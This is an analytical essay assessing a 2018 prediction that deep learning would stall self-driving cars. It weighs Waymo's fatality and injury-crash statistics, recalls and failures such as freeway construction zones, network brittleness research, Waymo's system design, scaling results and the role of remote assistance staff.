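Brandom cited RAND's estimate that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to provide good evidence that it is safer than human drivers. The estimate uses the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly that deadly, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be exp(−1.09 × *n* / 100 million). This chance falls to 5% at *n* ≈ 275 million, so a fleet as deadly as human drivers would be unlikely to get that far without a death.

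Waymo's 271.3 million miles fell just short in June, and at its current pace it passed 275 million in July. But its record is clean only if one leaves out deaths that other drivers caused. Waymos had been in three known fatal crashes by August 2026:

- **San Francisco, January 2025.** A Tesla going about 98 miles per hour hit several vehicles at a red light, including an empty Waymo, according to DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*, a law firm's summary. A 27-year-old man died.
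- **Tempe, Arizona, September 2025.** A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit him and drove away.
- **Dallas, August 2026.** A driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo, which slowed down before the collision, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported.

Reyes Law, another law firm, also counted three and said that the records did not establish that a Waymo had caused a death. A fourth case may follow, because on 16 November a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo in Phoenix, leaving the speeding car's driver in critical condition.

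Counting only deaths that a Waymo caused is reasonable because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so it is roughly the number of deaths each driver causes per mile. By that measure, Waymo has zero deaths and narrowly passes. One such death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The alternative is to count every fatal crash, whoever was at fault, for both Waymo and human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable streets. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six over their mileage to June, and they were in two. If their true rate were the same as human drivers', the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. The Dallas crash slightly weakens the evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

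So Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than human drivers, but the evidence is borderline by the usual standard. Waymo says it has too few miles to test fatalities separately. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that a billion miles would be needed. That is stricter than RAND's test, but with that many miles, a few deaths would not make the result meaningless.

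### School buses, floods and roadworks

Brandom's "fluke-y accidents" have continued. In the fall of 2025, Waymos in Atlanta and Austin illegally drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo issued a recall in December, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update for the whole fleet. Hawkins (2026) noted in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that a software fix had failed to resolve some of the company's problems. Federal investigators are also looking into a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

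That same December, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Many Waymos stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, partly because so many of them sent help requests to remote staff at once. Waymo suspended service. It then changed the software to give the cars more information about power failures, but it would take another blackout of the same size to show whether the change works.

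Floodwater swept away a Waymo car in San Antonio in the spring of 2026, and the company temporarily stopped service there. It also paused service in Atlanta that May because its cars had trouble with flooded roads.

Freeway construction zones are the clearest example of a recurring problem. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes again in November, little more than three months after the company ended its first freeway pause. California called them an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). On 30 November, Waymo issued two recalls of all 4,488 of its cars, one over closed freeway lanes and the other because some cars had failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It is too early to know whether these fixes will last.

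Baidu has had a similar problem to Waymo's. In Wuhan in the spring of 2026, a system failure stopped many of its robotaxis in traffic at once, some with passengers inside. Little is publicly known about the cause or the fix.

These failures are compatible with a falling injury rate. Most of them involved a car that stopped in a bad place or drove slowly where it shouldn't, and people usually avoided getting hurt. They are also rare per mile. Suppose that a car makes some strange mistake once every five million miles. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter will make it ten times, and if the fleet doubles in size, the public will hear about it twice as often even though no car has become worse. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimated that American self-driving cars had 5.4 incidents causing injury or damage per million miles in 2025, down from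 9.4 in 2024, while the total nearly doubled. (The fall in the rate is probably exaggerated, because regulators stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in June 2025.)

Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets, so they don't show whether its cars are safe on freeways, where a car that enters a construction zone could kill someone. Also, every Waymo runs similar software, so a situation that confuses one car can confuse hundreds at once. Human drivers make more mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at the same time. A low crash rate over 271 million miles gives only limited reassurance about such a widespread failure if it happens once every few years.

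### Was there a plateau?

Driverless cars' accidents have become milder. Brandom wrote that they would become neither rarer nor milder if the cars could not generalize. Waymo's reduction in serious-injury crashes was 85% in its 2025 paper, 92% by the end of that year, 94% by March 2026 and 95% by June. The last three figures are what one would expect if the number of serious crashes had stayed at three while the cars drove another 100 million miles. The crash count could still rise, because Waymo leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report.

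The evidence that accidents have become rarer is weaker than one might expect. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes. In Waymo's own data, the reduction in injury crashes has grown only from 79% to 82% since the 2025 paper. The rate of injury crashes therefore looks rather flat, though the cars may have improved somewhat, since they took on harder streets over this period.

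Waymo's rate is flat, but at about a fifth of the human rate. Brandom was warning about cars that would never become safe enough, so his plateau claim is mostly wrong for Waymo. He was right that strange failures would persist, and companies have found them harder to fix than a software recall suggests. Still, these failures have not stopped the cars from becoming safer than human drivers on city streets.

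If "reliably avoid accidents" means having fewer injury crashes than human drivers, Waymo met that standard on surface streets, and its researchers had published good evidence of this by 2024, from 7.1 million driverless miles. That was about six years after Brandom's article, which fits the delay claim's "years" rather than its "decades". If the cars must also be shown to meet the standard on freeways, or if every major company has to meet it, it has not yet been met.

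## Was deep learning's weakness with unfamiliar situations the cause?

Deep learning's weakness with unfamiliar situations was real and probably slowed self-driving cars down, but companies got driverless taxis onto the road by using more deep learning.

Brandom's explanation depends on three premises: deep learning can only interpolate, driving keeps producing cases unlike the training examples, and no amount of extra data can close the gap. Few people in the industry would dispute the second premise, but the other two have held up less well.

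### The polar bear and the one-pixel shift

The polar bear study that Brandom described was almost certainly by Azulay and Weiss. They showed a network frames from a BBC film in which a polar bear barely moves, yet the network's output changed sharply. Brandom blamed small shifts in the background, but in their example the bear's posture changes. The wrong labels he listed aren't in the paper's text and may come from the accompanying video.

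In their main experiment, Azulay and Weiss tested three networks on 200 random photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. They placed each photograph inside a larger frame and moved it up or down. For about 28% of the photographs, moving the picture by a single pixel pushed the correct label into or out of the network's top five guesses. The deeper networks were more accurate than the older, shallower one, but also less stable.

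They gave two reasons. First, these networks shrink an image as they process it, keeping only some of the values at each stage, so a slightly shifted object can produce quite different numbers. One network shrank images 45-fold in each direction, so it might need 45² = 2,025 shifted copies of every training picture to learn to ignore position. Second, photographers tend to put their subjects in similar places, so ordinary photographs don't supply that variety.

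Six years later the fault was smaller but still there. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) looked for any one-pixel shift that would change a network's label for an image. They found one for about 14% of images with ResNet50, which was also in the 2018 study, and for about 7% with DINOv2, a much newer model. But OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion captioned images, did no better than ResNet50, so a huge dataset did not reliably fix the problem. The networks' internal descriptions of images were more fragile than the labels. In the best models, a one-pixel shift could significantly change the description for about 40% of images. Shifman and Weiss reduced this to below 5% by having the software select the same part of the picture each time, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point and required no retraining.

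Brandom was therefore right that networks were surprisingly brittle, and they still are to some extent. But misreading one frame need not matter for a car, because the next arrives a fraction of a second later and other sensors are measuring the same object. Misreadings mattered in the Uber crash because the software changed its prediction of Herzberg's path whenever it changed her label.

### What happened to chatbots

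Marcus's claim that chatbots needed more than data has held up much worse. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject and write working software, even when nobody has made quite the same request before. They are deep neural networks, and their developers improved them largely by adding text and computing power. Developers also trained them on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, so Marcus could fairly reply that data wasn't everything, but these methods add to a neural network's training rather than replace the network.

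By 2023, Marcus was objecting to the reliability of language models. In *Rethinking “driverless cars”*, he wrote that they "hallucinate a lot" and handle outliers badly. He concluded that transformers, the type of network behind them, would not get cars to Level 5.

Rodney Brooks shares some of this distrust. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for using software functions that did not exist. But in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reported real progress in coding assistants and expected language models to become useful when engineers surround them with mechanisms that limit what they can do. Waymo has built its cars in much the same way.

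### How a Waymo drives

Waymo has described its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Both are partly advertising, but they are specific enough to compare with what Brandom reported.

A Waymo has three kinds of sensors. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects with laser pulses, cameras detect signs and the colors of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through rain, fog and dust. The car also carries a detailed map that Waymo made in advance, so its computer can focus on changes such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

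A large neural network, which Waymo calls its foundation model, turns all this into a driving plan. One part combines the sensor readings and picks out objects quickly enough for the car to react. A slower part, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this part can signal that the car should turn around or take another route, even if the lane beside the fire is clear. This slower part can't control the car by itself because it is too slow, and it is poor at judging space. The network then predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path.

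Separate software checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to imitate it. They train in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts to them, unlike in a replay of recorded traffic. Another network, the Critic, searches records of real driving for mistakes. Waymo generates better responses to the situations where they happened, trains the driving software on those responses, and tests the new version in simulation before releasing it.

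Waymo has mostly moved away from hand-written rules, the opposite of the shift that Brandom and Axios reported in 2018. It has merged many specialized models, such as one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights, into a few large ones that learn what is relevant from data instead of relying on "brittle human priors". The final check still enforces some hard limits, but it also uses machine learning.

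Brandom doubted that rules would help because perception would still depend on deep learning. Waymo's perception does still depend on deep learning, but uses more than one kind of sensor. Lidar should have detected the white trailer that a Tesla missed in 2016, even in bright sunlight.

### Is one network enough?

Some companies want to go further and use an end-to-end system, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, the British company Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi as developers of such systems. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried the approach and found that such systems fall short of its "safety bar" at the scale it operates on. In its own post, Waymo objects that nobody can easily tell how such a system reaches its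 decisions, so its failures are hard to anticipate.

Waymo's rivals say their networks can reason much as people do, and some of them consider detailed maps unnecessary. If they are right, they could skip much of the work that Waymo has spent more than 15 years on, and enter new cities faster and more cheaply. They can also argue that Waymo and other companies have steadily replaced specialized modules with larger networks, and that this trend will probably continue beyond Waymo's current design.

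The two sides' methods overlap, since Waymo also trains its foundation model end to end, in the sense that corrections flow back through the whole network. Waymo's model differs by also producing a readable list of objects and road features, which the safety software can check.

Waymo has an interest in persuading regulators that there is no shortcut. It also called upgrading a driver-assistance system to full autonomy a "false summit". Electrek interpreted this as aimed at Tesla in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Tesla's driverless cars in Austin have shown that an end-to-end system using only cameras can carry passengers with no employee aboard, but they have not driven nearly far enough to show that the system is as safe as Waymo's. Waymo has not published the tests that its rivals' approach supposedly failed.

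Every company in this dispute relies on deep learning, and that matters more for Brandom's argument than their disagreement about how much to build around it.

### Does more data keep helping?

Some of the proof that Marcus said was missing in 2018 now exists. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo's researchers trained a family of transformers on about 500,000 hours of driving to predict how traffic would move and plan the car's path. Performance improved as a power law with the computing power used for training, as it does for language models. The models that did better in training also tended to do better when the researchers tested their driving.

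Under a power law, progress is predictable but requires rapidly increasing amounts of computing power. If error is proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is computing power and *a* is a constant, each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were 20%, for example, halving the error would take about 1,300 times as much computing power.

This is good evidence against a plateau, at least over the range that Waymo tested. It is weaker evidence against Marcus, who was worried about the rarest situations, because a model can remain bad at those while its average performance steadily improves. He had made this argument since at least 2016, when he told an interviewer that a person who has rarely seen a parade can still work out that it is best to stop and wait, whereas a car may be confused by the crowd. He repeated it in *Face it, self-driving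 cars still haven’t earned their stripes* in August 2023, after a robotaxi got stuck in wet concrete. He acknowledged that rain and snow had become less of a problem, but wrote that however much data the cars get, "there's always something new".

He was right about that. In August 2026, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* reported that the cars kept running into situations for which they had no script. Waymo says it can't find every edge case by driving on real roads, which is one reason it relies on simulation. But a car doesn't need to know how to handle every surprise, because it can often avoid hurting anyone by slowing down or stopping, and then get help.

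### The people who help

The skeptics' best remaining argument is that if a person has to help whenever something strange happens, the person is doing the generalizing that the network can't. Marcus wrote in 2023 that companies like Cruise were offering "remotely-assisted driving", which he considered little different from driver assistance with the assistant outside the car. He expected that within a few years people would look back on the industry as an "epic fail", because of outliers and AI that could not reason well enough.

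Brooks made a similar case in mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He counted three groups of people supporting Waymo's cars: customer service agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who do jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The need for remote staff is more relevant to deep learning than the need for someone to close doors, which the cars lack the hardware to do themselves.

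According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these staff don't watch the cars continuously. The car sends them a question when it needs information, and its software can reject their answer. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a team based in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, could move a stopped car. Tesla allows its staff more control. They can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on an investigation into seven American companies.

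All seven refused to tell the senator how often remote staff step in, but Waymo's staffing figures give an upper limit on the time staff could spend on each ride. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which gave more than 400,000 rides a week. That comes to about 11,800 hours of staff time a week, or less than two minutes per ride even if the staff were always busy. The real figure must be lower, but two minutes is enough to answer several short questions, so staff could still be helping on most trips. Cruise, by contrast, had more support staff than vehicles in 2023, according to Marcus.

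Giving a car two minutes of advice is very different from driving it. Remote staff mainly help cars that are stuck or can't determine how to proceed, and their advice usually comes too late to prevent a crash. Waymo puts the typical delay at 150 milliseconds each way for its American centers and 250 for those abroad, and the person then has to understand the scene and reply. If a child runs into the road, the car must respond without help. Brandom's article was about accidents, and in most of those, remote staff can't be making up for a network that fails to generalize.

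Remote workers' mistakes can still be dangerous. Federal investigators found that one Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, which the software did not reject. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, which they were programmed to treat as four-way stops. But they sometimes asked a person to confirm, which caused the backlog of requests. The cars already had the right rule, so the backlog was more a failure of planning than of deep learning.

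Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers and that the useful question is whether the car and its helper are safe enough together. He is right about safety, and Waymo's crash record already measures the two together. The skeptics have a stronger case on autonomy. strangecosmos's *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* cites an October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI research until 2022 and also considers the problem unsolved. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money, so it is hard to excuse the companies for refusing to publish it.

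### Hand-written rules for every street?

In *I lost my license*, Marcus passed on a rumor in the fall of 2023 that Waymo needed several hand-written rules for each small stretch of road. If so, expanding to each new city would be slow and expensive. He also cited Piekniewski, who counted six self-driving companies out of business and three struggling, after the industry had spent about $100 billion. Piekniewski seemed nearly ready to give up on self-driving cars, but Marcus was a little more hopeful. He thought they would eventually be safer than human drivers, but only with a smarter kind of AI that could reason.

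Waymo's expansion makes the rumor hard to believe. Brooks counted five cities with Waymo service in 2025 and expected ten by the end of 2026, but The Star reported that Waymo had passed ten by August. Writing rules for each street at that speed would take an enormous staff.

The suspicion was partly justified, though. Waymo still maps each city in detail, tests there, and usually starts with a limited area or group of riders. In Houston, it didn't open the service to everyone until 20 August (Waymo, 2026). A human driver who moves to Houston needs none of this preparation, and a Level 5 car would have to manage without it too.

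Marcus's phrase "epic fail" fits Cruise well but Waymo badly. Some of his other forecasts from 2023 are holding up. He doubted that remotely assisted cars would make a profit soon, and thought private owners would not be running their cars as robotaxis this decade.

### Other reasons for the delay

Arizona had allowed cars with nobody inside since early 2018, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public there until October 2020, so regulation can't explain the first delay. Regulation mattered more in San Francisco, where Waymo had to wait until August 2023 for permission to charge for driverless rides around the clock. The pandemic interrupted Waymo's service in 2020, but that delayed it by months, and the 2018 and 2019 deadlines had already passed.

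Expensive lidar and computers made large fleets hard to afford, but Waymo could have paid for a few dozen driverless cars in 2018 if it had trusted them. The collapse of companies such as Argo AI also reduced competition and investment, though these companies failed partly because investors lost patience with the delay.

The best rival explanation is probably the difficulty of proving that the cars were safe. A company has to collect a lot of evidence before it removes the safety driver, and this would take time even if the software were already good enough. But the two explanations overlap. Engineers can't tell from a large network's code how it will behave, and they can't assume that it will handle an unfamiliar situation sensibly, so they need millions of miles of testing. If deep learning had generalized as reliably as Brandom's critics hoped, much less testing would have been enough.

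### Was deep learning a dead end?

Brandom identified what was probably the largest technical cause of the delay. Deep learning alone was not enough. Waymo, the company with the best record, added lidar, maps, independent checks and human helpers because it did not trust a network to handle everything by itself.

But the article also suggested that the cars might never become safe enough if they kept relying on deep learning. That was wrong for robotaxis on city streets. Between 2018 and 2026, the neural networks in Waymo's cars became larger and took over more of the work, and the company removed its safety drivers without waiting for the new kind of AI that Marcus thought it would need. A neural network with hard limits around it partly fits the hybrid approach he has long recommended, but the network does most of the driving, and Waymo has been reducing the role of hand-written knowledge.

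Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each addition contributes, because none has published crash rates with the safety checks or remote staff removed. Level 5 also remains an open question, because a car that could drive anywhere would have to manage without a carefully prepared service area.

Freeway construction zones may be a better test than the pogo stick. They are common, but the cones, signs and closed lanes are arranged differently each time, so a car has to generalize from the zones in its training data. Waymo has now had to stop freeway service twice because of them. If retraining on more examples fixes the problem for good, the claim that data can't make cars fully self-driving will have little support left. If the cars keep driving into closed lanes after several more updates, Marcus will have a stronger case than he has had since 2023.
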